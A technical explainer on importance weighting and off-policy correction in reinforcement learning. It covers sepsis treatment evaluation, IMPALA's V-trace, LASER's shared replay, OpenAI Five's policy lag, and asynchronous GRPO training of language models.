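**Per-decision weighting** weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it, since a treatment on day three can't affect what happened on day one. It needs no assumptions beyond those of ordinary weighting. If each of the 100 decisions in the example produced a reward, the mean squared weights of those rewards would average 13 instead of 50. Gottesman's group mention glucose control in diabetes as a suitable case, with a reward at every step for staying in range. In the sepsis records, the only reward comes after all the decisions, so per-decision weighting changes nothing. The same is true of any system whose outcome comes only at the end of the sequence.

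**Sequential doubly robust estimation.** Jiang and Li extended the doubly robust estimator to sequences in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. Their method needs an outcome model m̂(x, a) that predicts the total reward from the current step onwards if the target policy takes over after action a. The analyst starts at the last decision and works backwards:

estimateₜ = m̂(xₜ, π) + wₜ × [rₜ + estimateₜ₊₁ − m̂(xₜ, aₜ)]

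Here wₜ is the weight of decision t alone, and the estimate after the last step is zero. As with single decisions, the result is unbiased if the propensities are correct, and a good model lowers its variance.

Even with a perfect model, the product of the weights up to each step multiplies the random part of the outcome. Jiang and Li prove that if every history leads to its own state, no unbiased estimator can have a smaller variance than theirs has with a perfect model. Suppose 80% of patients survive regardless of treatment, and nothing in their records predicts who will. The smallest possible standard error for 10,000 histories from the example is then 2.8 percentage points at 100 decisions and 20 points at 200. It would be 0.4 points with 10,000 fresh histories collected under the policy being evaluated.

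*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) likewise warns that doubly robust estimates still depend on the effective sample size. In the sepsis data, Gottesman's group also found that their learned policy appeared better than the doctors under the self-normalized doubly robust estimate, but this advantage disappeared when they used per-decision weights without an outcome model. The outcome model was too optimistic, since its own estimate could reach 70 on a scale where about 50 already meant that nobody died.

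**State-visitation weights.** Two histories can reach the same state by different routes. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) uses this to replace the long product with two factors:

w = [d_π(x) / d_π₀(x)] × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)]

The first factor compares how often each policy visits state x, and the second is the ordinary weight for the current decision. If the state in the example is just the previous action, the target policy visits the two states 60% and 40% of the time, and the logging policy visits each half the time. The mean squared weight is then 1.04 × 1.04 = 1.08, whether the sequence has 100 decisions or 200.

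This improvement rests on the strong assumption that the state contains everything about the past that affects later states and rewards. If the state omits how much fluid a patient has already received, for example, the estimator treats patients with different prospects as interchangeable. Adding more of the history makes the assumption safer but reduces the benefit, and if the state contains the entire history, the first factor is the product of all the earlier weights. The log must also include every state that the target policy would visit, and the analyst has to estimate the visitation ratio. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) combines the ratio with an outcome model, and setting the model's predictions to zero recovers the weighting-only version.

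The sepsis states probably don't meet this assumption. Gottesman's group sorted patients into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on just 26% of treatments. With 200 states, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. If the states captured what matters for survival, such arbitrary choices should have had a much smaller effect.

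### What newer clinical evaluations report

Gottesman's group advised researchers to evaluate policies close to what doctors already do, to allow more than one action per state, and to inspect the weights. Some later studies report the effective sample size. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) analysed 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III with time steps of one, two, four and eight hours, using 15% of the stays, about 2,750, to compare candidate policies. The effective sample size reached at most about 80 with one-hour steps but exceeded 350 with eight-hour steps, because longer steps leave fewer decisions per stay at which the policy and the doctors can differ.

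A step as long as eight hours can hide a fall in blood pressure and the treatment that corrected it. Jeter's group had already criticized four-hour steps for this. A policy that decides every eight hours also can't respond to what happens in between.

Sun and Tang softened their policies more than Komorowski's group had, by following the estimated clinicians' policy 10% of the time. When the recorded treatment differs from the one the original policy would choose, the weight is then multiplied by 0.1 instead of almost zero. They also capped the product of these factors. The softened policy is easier to evaluate, but it isn't quite the policy a hospital would use. Over 14 decisions, it has only a 23% chance of never using the clinicians' policy.

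Sun and Tang's comparison of candidate policies also bears on the AI Clinician's high score. On a scale where 100 means that everyone survives, policies with a small effective sample size had estimates close to 100, and estimates fell as the effective sample size rose. Selecting the policy with the highest estimate would therefore tend to favor those with the least evidence behind them. Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size before choosing. With one-hour steps, one selected policy scored 95.8 on the test patients, with an effective sample size of 48. Its 95% confidence interval, from 93.5 to 97.9, includes the clinicians' value of 94.1.

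Reweighting can also fail on short sequences if overlap is poor. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drugs for preventing further strokes in 44,894 Korean patients, with only two decisions per patient. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the records, or about 94 patients. The 0.6 and 0.4 example would need about 157 decisions to lose the same proportion. Rhee attributes the loss to rare treatments, such as anticoagulants without a statin, which 2.5% of the patients received. He proposes a minimum effective sample size of 10% of the records and notes that three highly cited clinical studies, including the one on the AI Clinician, did not report theirs.

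Rhee instead used fitted Q-evaluation, which avoids weights by training a model to predict outcomes under the target policy from one decision to the next. The learned policy's estimated advantage over the doctors was 0.0069, on a scale where the smallest difference that matters to patients is 0.167. But the reward partly reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. After Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from their condition at admission, the advantage fell to 0.0033 and was no longer statistically significant. The subtraction may also have removed up to 27% of any real benefit, by his estimate, but correcting for that would still leave the advantage far too small to matter to patients.

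## IMPALA and V-trace: clipped corrections for game-playing agents

A program that learns to play a video game can generate new records and store the exact probability of every action, whereas the sepsis researchers couldn't add patients to their log and had no record of the doctors' propensities. But the program's records usually come from a slightly outdated policy, because the machines that play the game and the machine that updates the policy work at different speeds. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) presented a DeepMind system of this kind, with a correction for the lag called V-trace that combines clipped importance weights with a learned prediction of future rewards.

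### How the queue creates the lag

IMPALA divides the work between many actors, which play, and a learner, which updates the policy. Each actor copies the learner's latest policy and plays a fixed number of steps with it, 100 in the three-dimensional tasks of DeepMind Lab and 20 in Atari games. It then puts the trajectory in a queue, along with the probabilities its copy of the policy gave to the actions. It fetches the newest policy and continues playing without waiting for the learner. The learner takes trajectories from the queue in batches, typically of 32, and updates the policy after each batch. The policy that produced a trajectory may therefore be several updates old by the time the learner processes that trajectory.

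A synchronous system avoids this lag by waiting for every copy of the game to finish before each update, but the slowest copy then limits the speed of the whole system. IMPALA processed up to 250,000 frames per second, over 30 times as many as a single-machine version of A3C, an earlier method whose workers compute their own updates. On a set of 30 DeepMind Lab tasks, IMPALA needed about ten hours to reach the performance that A3C approached after seven and a half days.

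GA3C, an earlier system with a similar queue-based design, became unstable because of the lag. Its developers added a tiny constant to the action probabilities, which only partly solved the problem.

### The V-trace target

The learner trains a policy π and an outcome model V̂(x), which predicts the total reward from situation x onwards if π plays the rest of the game. A reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times its size, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. After each batch, the learner moves its prediction for every recorded situation xₛ towards a number vₛ, the V-trace target:

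vₛ = V̂(xₛ) + Σₜ γᵗ⁻ˢ × (cₛ × cₛ₊₁ × … × cₜ₋₁) × δₜ

where t runs over the n steps from s onwards and

δₜ = ρₜ × [rₜ + γV̂(xₜ₊₁) − V̂(xₜ)]

The square bracket is the surprise at step t. It compares the prediction before the step with the reward received plus the discounted prediction after it, so it is positive if the step went better than expected. Both ρₜ and cₜ are wₜ, the importance weight of decision t, clipped at separate limits:

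ρₜ = min(ρ̄, wₜ) and cₜ = min(c̄, wₜ), with ρ̄ at least as large as c̄

The weight ρₜ reduces the effect of a surprise if the current policy would rarely take the action that caused it. The product of the c's controls how much a surprise at step t changes the target for the earlier step s. For t = s, the product is empty and equals 1.

A program computes the targets backwards from the end of the trajectory, using an equivalent recursive form:

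vₛ = V̂(xₛ) + δₛ + γcₛ × [vₛ₊₁ − V̂(xₛ₊₁)]

Take a game with three steps in which the only reward, 1, comes at the end. Let γ and both limits be 1. The learner predicted 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for the three situations, and the importance weights of the three actions are 0.5, 2 and 1.5. The targets are then

- step 3: 0.6 + 1 × (1 − 0.6) = 1
- step 2: 0.5 + 1 × (0.6 − 0.5) + 1 × (1 − 0.6) = 1
- step 1: 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.4) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7

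The target for step 1 is halfway between the old prediction of 0.4 and the observed reward of 1, because the current policy is half as likely to take the first action as the policy that logged it. Without the limits, the targets for the three steps would be 1.15, 1.9 and 1.2, although nobody can earn more than 1 in this game.

If neither limit takes effect, the recursion is the sequential doubly robust estimator described earlier, with an outcome model that makes the same prediction for every action. With no lag, all the weights are 1, and the target is the sum of the n discounted rewards plus the discounted prediction for the situation that follows. The same formula therefore works for fresh and outdated records, which Espeholt and colleagues mention as an advantage over Retrace, the closest earlier method.

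The policy update uses the same quantities. The learner changes the policy's parameters in the direction

ρₛ × ∇log π(aₛ | xₛ) × [rₛ + γvₛ₊₁ − V̂(xₛ)]

where ∇log π(aₛ | xₛ) is the direction that makes the recorded action more likely. An action that did better than predicted thus becomes more likely, and one that did worse becomes less likely. The subtracted prediction V̂(xₛ), called the baseline, reduces the variance of the update.

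### The policy that V-trace evaluates

Clipping ρ changes which policy the outcome model ends up describing. The predictions stop changing, on average, when the expected surprise, weighted by ρ, is zero in every situation. Write Q(x, a) for the expected reward of action a plus the discounted prediction for the situation that follows. Since the old policy π₀ chose the recorded actions, the condition is

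Σₐ π₀(a | x) × min(ρ̄, π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) × [Q(x, a) − V̂(x)] = 0

Multiplying π₀ into the minimum gives

Σₐ min(ρ̄π₀(a | x), π(a | x)) × [Q(x, a) − V̂(x)] = 0

so V̂(x) must be a weighted average of the Q(x, a). Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities:

π_ρ̄(a | x) = min(ρ̄π₀(a | x), π(a | x)) / Σ_b min(ρ̄π₀(b | x), π(b | x))

This is the implied policy, and V-trace learns its value instead of the value of the current policy π. The implied policy equals π when ρ has no limit and approaches the old policy π₀ as the limit approaches zero. For limits in between, it lies between the two.

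The limit on c does not affect the result, because once the expected weighted surprise is zero in every situation, multiplying it by any product of earlier c's still gives zero.

Suppose each game lasts one step and offers two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. The old policy chose them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and the current policy chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the current policy's true value is 0.9. V-trace estimates the value of an implied policy, which chooses each action in proportion to the smaller of its current probability and the ρ limit times its old probability. With a limit of 1, that minimum is 0.1 for both actions, so the implied policy picks each half the time and V-trace gives 0.5. With a limit of 5, the minima are 0.5 and 0.1, so V-trace gives 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. With a limit of 9 or more, no weight is clipped and V-trace gives the correct value.

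| Limit on ρ | ρ for the action worth 1 | ρ for the action worth 0 | Value that V-trace learns | Effective sample size of 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 360 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 219 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 143 |
| 9 or more | 9 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 123 |

More records don't reduce this bias. V-trace's estimate can also be too high, unlike the clipped estimates at Bing, which were safe lower bounds for non-negative outcomes. If the two rewards are swapped, the true value of the current policy is 0.1, but V-trace with a limit of 1 still gives 0.5. Any action the old policy never took has an implied probability of zero, whatever the limit, so V-trace can't make up for missing overlap.

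The bias is much smaller when the policy lag is short. Suppose each update raises the probability of the rewarded action by 0.02, starting from 0.5. With a ρ limit of 1, V-trace then underestimates the current policy's value by 1 percentage point after one update, 4.4 points after five and 7.5 points after ten. For actors only a few updates behind, this bias may be acceptable in exchange for stable training.

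### Why c needs a limit of its own

The weight ρ appears only once in each term of the target, but the c's multiply along the trajectory, as the weights did in the sepsis records. In the earlier example, where one policy had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and the other had 0.6 and 0.4, the product of 100 unclipped weights had a mean square of 50. If each c is capped at 1, the product cannot exceed 1.

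The drawback of clipping is that later surprises have less effect on earlier targets. In that example, clipping turns the weights of 1.2 and 0.8 into 1 and 0.8, so the average c is 0.9. The average product is 0.35 after ten steps and 0.005 after 50, so a reward 50 steps ahead has almost no direct effect on the target. Learning is slower because the learner has to pass the information back through its predictions over many updates.

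Espeholt and colleagues prove that the limit on c affects this speed and the variance but not the final values. The proof assumes that the learner stores a separate prediction for every situation and keeps encountering all of them, that the two policies overlap to some degree in each, and that both policies stay fixed. In practice, a neural network shares its parameters across situations, and the policy changes before the predictions have settled. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes fast implementations of V-trace and related methods, says that lowering the limit on c reduces variance and adds bias. This is consistent with the proof because the bias comes from unfinished predictions. A lower limit makes the target rely more on them and so inherit more of their errors.

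### V-trace against weaker corrections

Espeholt's group compared V-trace with three alternatives on five DeepMind Lab tasks. The first used no correction. The second added 0.000001 to the action probabilities, as in GA3C. The third, which the group called 1-step importance sampling, applied clipped weights to the policy update but left the outcome model uncorrected.

To increase the lag, the researchers repeated the comparison but drew half of every batch at random from a replay buffer, which stored the 10,000 most recent trajectories. The table gives the average score of the best three of 24 hyperparameter settings.

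| Correction | Water maze | Keys and doors | Laser tag | Goal finding | Fruit collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay: V-trace | 46.8 | 32.9 | 31.3 | 229.2 | 43.8 |
| No replay: 1-step weights | 51.8 | 35.9 | 25.4 | 215.8 | 43.7 |
| No replay: small constant | 44.2 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 107.7 | 41.5 |
| No replay: none | 40.3 | 29.1 | 5.0 | 94.9 | 16.1 |
| Half replay: V-trace | 47.1 | 35.8 | 34.5 | 250.8 | 46.9 |
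| Half replay: 1-step weights | 54.7 | 34.4 | 26.4 | 204.8 | 41.6 |
| Half replay: small constant | 30.4 | 30.2 | 3.9 | 101.5 | 37.6 |
| Half replay: none | 35.0 | 21.1 | 2.8 | 85.0 | 11.2 |

Even without replay, leaving the lag uncorrected cut the score by more than half on three tasks. Correcting only the policy update recovered most of this loss and scored higher than V-trace on two tasks. Correcting the outcome model mattered more when half of the data came from replay. V-trace then had the highest score on four of the five tasks and was the only method that gained from replay on all five. In the water maze, however, the simpler 1-step weights still scored higher.

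Each score in this table is an average of only three selected runs and has no error bar, so small differences mean little. The differences between weighting and not weighting are large enough to trust. In a separate experiment, the researchers controlled how many updates the actor lagged behind the learner, and V-trace also withstood longer lags better than no correction or the small constant.

The group tried ρ limits of 1, 10 and 100, and 1 worked best for training, even though a limit of 10 would have removed all bias from the long-run values in the two-action example. The weights in a typical batch were probably close to 1, so a low limit would have added little bias while still protecting the learner from occasional extreme records.

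### When most of the data are old

A short queue avoids most of the bias, but the learner uses each record only once. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay*, Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan (2019) wanted to reuse records many times and let agents learn from each other's records. Their agent, LASER, used V-trace with a replay buffer of ten million observations, which were far more outdated than the data IMPALA's actors produce.

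They first showed how severe V-trace's bias can be, using the mirrored policies of the two-action example with a small probability φ in place of 0.1. With a ρ limit of 1, the implied policy picks each action half the time, however small φ is.

They then proved that V-trace can train the policy towards the wrong action, even if the learner already knows the best achievable value of every situation. Under the current policy, clipping has the same effect as multiplying the value of each action by min(1, ρ̄π₀ / π). In their counterexample, two actions are worth 2 and 5, the old policy chose them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the current policy chooses each half the time. With ρ̄ = 1, the factors are 1 and 0.2. The actions count as 2 and 1, so the update makes the worse action more likely.

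Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the policy ends up always choosing the worse action, but they keep the factors at their starting values. If we recompute the factors as the policy changes, the policy stops shifting when the better action has a probability of 0.25. It still earns only 2.75 on average, while the best policy earns 5.

The counterexample also leaves out the baseline, for simplicity. IMPALA subtracts its prediction for the situation from the outcome, and V-trace would learn a prediction of 2.5 here. The two actions then count as 1 × (2 − 2.5) = −0.5 and 0.2 × (5 − 2.5) = 0.5, so in this case the baseline prevents the failure and the update correctly favours the better action.

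However, it doesn't correct the predictions for later situations. Suppose one action leads to the earlier two-action game, in which the current policy would earn 0.9, and another gives a guaranteed reward of 0.7. If all the records come from the old policy, V-trace with a ρ limit of 1 values the game at 0.5, so the learner would prefer the action that gives 0.7.

### Mixing in fresh records

As a remedy, Schmitt and colleagues propose including some on-policy records in every batch. These records all have a weight of 1, so they reflect the true values and reduce the distortion from the other records. In the counterexample, let α be the share of records that are on-policy. If both policies reach the situation equally often, the better action's estimated value is 5α + 1 × (1 − α), while the worse action's is 2 in either kind of record. The ranking is correct once α exceeds one quarter.

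The necessary share is generally larger when clipping distorts the values more, and smaller when the best action is much better than the rest or when the current policy visits the situation more often than the old one did. A learner doesn't know these quantities in advance, and Schmitt's group left the problem of choosing α automatically to future research.

They tested fixed shares of fresh data on DMLab-30, 30 tasks from DeepMind Lab. Training was stable with one half, one quarter and one eighth fresh data, and it made the best use of the records at one eighth. Performance fell sharply when the learner drew every record from the replay buffer. The agent was still adding new trajectories to the buffer, but they made up very little of a random draw from ten million observations.

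One eighth worked in experiments on these tasks, but it would not be enough to rank the better action first in the counterexample above, which has no baseline.

### Rejecting records from a policy that is too different

The other remedy is to discard records for which the bias would be large. For every recorded situation, LASER computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the implied policy from the current one:

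Σₐ π(a | x) × log[π(a | x) / π_ρ̄(a | x)]

If this exceeds a fixed threshold, the learner ignores the record both when updating the policy and when training the outcome model. It also ends the sum in the V-trace target there, so later rewards in the trajectory don't affect the targets for earlier steps.

For the two-action example, with a current policy of (0.9, 0.1) and an implied policy of (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.37. If the old policy was (0.5, 0.5) and the current one is (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.004. A threshold between these numbers would keep the slightly outdated record and drop the very outdated one. The rule depends on how much the policies differ, not the record's age, so an old record remains usable wherever the policy has hardly changed.

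The test depends only on the situation and the two policies, not on which action the old policy took. Rejecting records because the recorded action has a small weight would remove some actions more often than others and introduce a new bias. If every available record for a situation comes from a very different policy, the test rejects them all and leaves nothing to learn from.

Schmitt and colleagues tested the rule by training ten agents simultaneously with a shared replay buffer and different hyperparameters, such as learning rates. The agents could develop quite different policies, so a lot of the shared data was far from any one agent's behaviour. Without the rejection rule, sharing gave worse results than learning only from fresh data, even when they raised the ρ limit to 2 or 4 to reduce the bias. With the rule, sharing improved the results.

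On DMLab-30, an agent without replay reached a median score of 85.5% of human performance. LASER reached 95.4% when each agent had its own buffer and 97.2% with a shared one. On 57 Atari games, a single LASER agent reached a median of 431% after 200 million steps per game, compared with 287.6% for an earlier version of IMPALA. This comparison overstates the benefit of replay because LASER also used a larger network. With nine agents sharing a buffer, the score was 423% after 60 million steps per agent, or 540 million steps in total.

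Logged data from these agents can also become outdated in a way that importance weights don't correct. The agents had a recurrent memory, a set of numbers that summarises the game so far, and each version of the network encodes that summary differently. A memory state stored by an old version may be meaningless in the current one. Before learning from an episode, LASER replayed it from the beginning through the current network to rebuild the memory.

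### OpenAI Five and the age of experience

OpenAI directly measured the harm from outdated data while training OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiments. The system used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, and did not use V-trace.

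A game could take up to two hours. In an early design, the machines finished a whole game before sending it to the learner, so some records were several hours and thousands of learning steps old. Berner and colleagues found that updates from such data were often useless or harmful. In the final design, the machines sent the learner a piece of the game after every 256 actions, or about 34 seconds of play, and fetched new parameters about once a minute.

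The team published a new version of the policy every 32 learning steps and measured policy lag in versions. To test the effect of lag, they made the playing machines queue finished records before sending them. A lag of about eight versions slowed training significantly, even though it amounted to only a few minutes in a ten-month project. They had expected such delays to do little harm, because each learning step was small and used a very large batch. Because of the slowdown, they aimed for a lag of between zero and one version.

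They also varied how often the learner used each record. Using each record two or three times could halve the speed of training, and using it eight times could prevent the system from learning to play competently. The final system used each record about once.

These experiments measure speed by the number of versions the system needed to reach a given skill level, which reflects the learner's work rather than the number of games played. If the system uses every record twice and needs twice as many versions, it needs about as many games as before. Repeating records therefore wasted computing power but not necessarily games. LASER's results count steps in the game, which makes reuse look better.

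This explains only part of the disagreement. When one eighth of its training data was fresh, LASER used each record about eight times on average and learned well, while OpenAI's system could fail with that much reuse. The two systems differed in games, algorithms and buffer sizes. Each of OpenAI's learning machines kept only 4,096 short samples, so the same records recurred quickly and the network could overfit to them. No experiment separated the effects of these differences.

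The OpenAI results also come from about a week of early training, with a batch size one eighth that of a later full run, and most settings were tested only once. The exact figures may not apply to the final system or to other games. Berner and colleagues suggested that methods more robust to off-policy data might help in a system like theirs.

Later systems still clip the weights, recompute predictions for the current policy and, where possible, keep the policy lag short. *Align and Filter* (2026) uses V-trace to estimate how much better each recorded action is than the current policy's average. *AcceRL* (2026), a system for training models that turn images and instructions into actions, recomputes its value predictions with the latest network before each use. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) sets a maximum policy lag when training language models.

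## Language models trained on answers from earlier checkpoints

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a trajectory is a whole answer. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program marks the final results right or wrong, and the learner makes the tokens of the better answers more likely. As in IMPALA, the machines that generate the records often run an older version of the policy than the learner has. But one answer can take many times longer to generate than another, and an answer earns no reward until it is complete.

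### Why long answers arrive late

In synchronous training, the learner waits for every answer in a batch before it updates the policy. In *DORA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this delay at the Chinese technology company Meituan. After 100 training steps, the average answer had 3,536 tokens and the longest had 30,720. If every token takes equally long, the model finishes the average answer in less than 12% of the time the longest one needs, and the hardware that generated it then sits idle.

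In asynchronous training, the learner updates the policy as soon as it has enough complete answers, without waiting for the rest. On 128 graphics processors (GPUs), Meituan's asynchronous system handled 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training. But asynchronous training also causes policy lag. Machines that never pause often generate answers with a policy several training steps old, as Dong, Goel and Yu (2026) explain in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*.

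*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) divides the lag between starting an answer and training on it into two parts. If the model starts an answer at version 10 and finishes it when the learner is at version 13, the generation lag is three versions. If the learner doesn't use the answer until version 15, the waiting lag is two more. In the paper's runs, the waiting lag kept growing when the machines wrote answers faster than the learner could use them. This waiting doesn't speed up training, because the learner is already fully occupied.

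When a new version of the model arrives, some systems use it to finish half-written answers. The importance weight remains correct if the log stores the probability with which each token was drawn, but the system has to reprocess all the text so far with the new parameters. DORA instead keeps old versions running until their answers are complete. This avoids the reprocessing, but the longest answers come entirely from the oldest versions.

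### One weight per token or one per answer

The importance weight of a whole answer is the product of the weights of its tokens, so its variance grows exponentially with length, as in the sepsis records. Many systems therefore multiply each token's update by that token's weight alone. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this corrects for the probability of a token given the text before it, but not for how often the policy would write that text.

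Suppose the old policy began half of its answers with token A and half with token B, while the current policy begins 90% with A. If both policies continue identically after each first token, every later token has a weight of 1, so the learner gives the continuations of A and B equal weight, although the current policy reaches A nine times as often. With whole-answer weights, answers that begin with A count 1.8 times and those that begin with B count 0.2 times.

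In long answers, the two kinds of weight can differ enormously. Take an answer of 1,000 tokens, of which 600 have a weight of 1.02 and 400 a weight of 0.98:

| Treatment | Weight used | Effect on this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token weights, limits 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.98 or 1.02 per token | No limit applies |
| Answer weight, no limit | 45 | Counts as 45 ordinary answers |
| Answer weight, capped at 8 | 8 | Counts as eight |
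| Answer weight, masked above 8 | 0 | Learner ignores it |
| Geometric mean, limits 0.8 and 1.2 | 1.004 | No limit applies |

A method called GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token weights, which is the answer weight raised to the power of one over the number of tokens. This mean shows whether the tokens have shifted consistently in one direction, but it doesn't correct for how often the current policy would write the answer.

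Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, uses token weights. It subtracts the average reward of all answers to the same problem from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. The result, the answer's advantage, is positive for better-than-average answers. GRPO takes its clipping rule from PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five. A capped weight still affects the update with limited force, whereas PPO's rule stops the update for a token once its weight passes 1.2 with a positive advantage or falls below 0.8 with a negative one. The rule still allows updates that would bring the weight back towards 1. *BAPO* (2025) reports that when the data was more outdated, this rule clipped more tokens, the model's choices lost variety faster and training became less stable.

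PPO's rule applies only to the token the old policy chose, whereas a strict trust region would limit the change in the probabilities of all possible tokens. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, measure this change by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities. They start from a known lower bound on the new policy's improvement, which subtracts four times the largest possible reward times the sum of these distances over all tokens in the answer. With rewards between −1 and 1, a distance of 0.001 at each of 1,000 tokens subtracts 4, although no policy can improve by more than 2. At this length, the bound can support a preference for smaller changes, but it can't guarantee that the new policy is better.

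A method called DPPO limits the change in the chosen token's probability rather than its weight. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, its weight is 10 and PPO's rule would stop a further increase, although the probability has risen by only 0.0009. A rise from 0.5 to 0.59 is a hundred times as large, but the weight is only 1.18, so PPO's rule doesn't apply.

### Wrong probabilities without any lag

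The recorded propensity can be wrong even when an answer comes from the current checkpoint. Most systems generate answers with one program, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute updates with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, the two programs implement the same operations differently, add numbers in different orders and use different precision. Because computers round intermediate results, the order of addition slightly changes the sum, and such differences pass through the later layers of the network.

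*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the probabilities that the two programs gave the same tokens when using the same parameters. The average difference was small, but it reached 1.0 for a few tokens, to which one program gave a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

*QaRL* (2026) separates this error from the effect of policy updates. Restated for an outdated answer, the weight of a token has two factors:

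w = [π_train(new) / π_train(old)] × [π_train(old) / π_gen(old)]

Here "train" and "gen" are the training and generating programs, and "old" and "new" are the earlier and current checkpoints. Suppose the generating program drew a token with probability 0.16 from the old checkpoint. The training program calculates the token's probability as 0.20 under the old checkpoint and 0.24 under the new one. The factors are 0.24/0.20 = 1.2 and 0.20/0.16 = 1.25, so the correct weight is 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. If the learner uses the training program's 0.20 as the propensity, it gets a weight of 1.2.

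Shortening the lag doesn't remove the second factor, the numerical discrepancy between training and inference. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this discrepancy as roughly constant during training, while the mismatch from policy lag grows with the updates. Operators can reduce the discrepancy with a more precise number format or with operations whose results don't depend on which other answers are in the batch. They should also pass the learner the token IDs instead of the text. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so a learner that splits it again may calculate probabilities for tokens the model never generated.

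Small per-token errors add up in whole-answer weights. *Stable Asynchrony* includes runs in which a model used software tools and wrote up to 12,288 tokens per answer. Even without lag, the effective sample size was 55% of the batch. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.7% per token could cause this in answers of the maximum length.

Generation settings can also remove overlap. Many systems exclude the least likely tokens when they generate text, which gives those tokens zero probability. Yang and colleagues turned this setting off in their experiments to preserve overlap.

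### Effective sample size before a collapse

*Stable Asynchrony* tracked several measurements while training Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. Answers could be up to ten updates old, and the learner capped their weights at 8. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed as a few answers came to dominate each update. The divergence between the generating and current policies then rose sharply, and accuracy fell.

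The order of events alone doesn't prove that a low effective sample size causes the failure, because the same weights also reflect the distance between the policies. An experiment that changes the updates is better evidence. The proposed method, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), keeps the cap of 8 but multiplies the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by

√(effective sample size now / effective sample size without lag)

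If the effective sample size falls to a quarter, the learning rate halves. The calculation uses the uncapped weights, because capping would hide the drop in effective sample size.

VCPO also changes the baseline that it subtracts from every reward. For answers with weights w, rewards R and gradients g, the baseline with the lowest variance is

b = Σ w²‖g‖²R / Σ w²‖g‖²

where ‖g‖ measures how strongly an answer would change the model's parameters. Suppose a correct answer with reward 1 has a weight of 8, a wrong answer with reward 0 has a weight of 1, and their gradients are equally large. With the average reward of 0.5 as the baseline, the correct answer enters the update with a factor of 8 × 0.5 = 4. The formula gives a baseline of 0.985 and reduces this factor to 0.12. The proof treats b as a constant, but the method estimates it from the same batch, which can introduce a small bias.

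| Task | Maximum lag | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025 (school competition, with tools) | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

In the last row, VCPO used 60% fewer GPU hours, partly because it ran for 220 steps instead of 300. It used about 45% fewer GPU hours per step. Training with VCPO remained stable at a lag of 128, although its speed advantage reached its maximum at a lag of ten.

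Dividing the learning rate by ten made the capped method more stable, but the model learned more slowly and reached a lower accuracy. In another comparison, at a lag of 12, masking whole answers discarded nearly all of them, whether the limit was 2 or 8. Token-level limits were less extreme but still unstable. Capping answer weights at 8 delayed collapse the longest. These runs used an older type of GPU with larger numerical discrepancies, which can cause collapse even without lag. They therefore show which methods withstand both problems together, but not the effect of lag alone.

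### The learning rate determines how much a lag matters

The effect of a ten-update lag depends on how far each update moves the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the lag and the size of the updates. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters using ordinary GRPO, with no extra correction for lag. The generating machines received new parameters every S updates, so the lag rose from zero to S − 1 and then fell back to zero. The table shows the number of updates before the training reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

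| Learning rate | New parameters every 8 updates | Every 16 updates | Every 32 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

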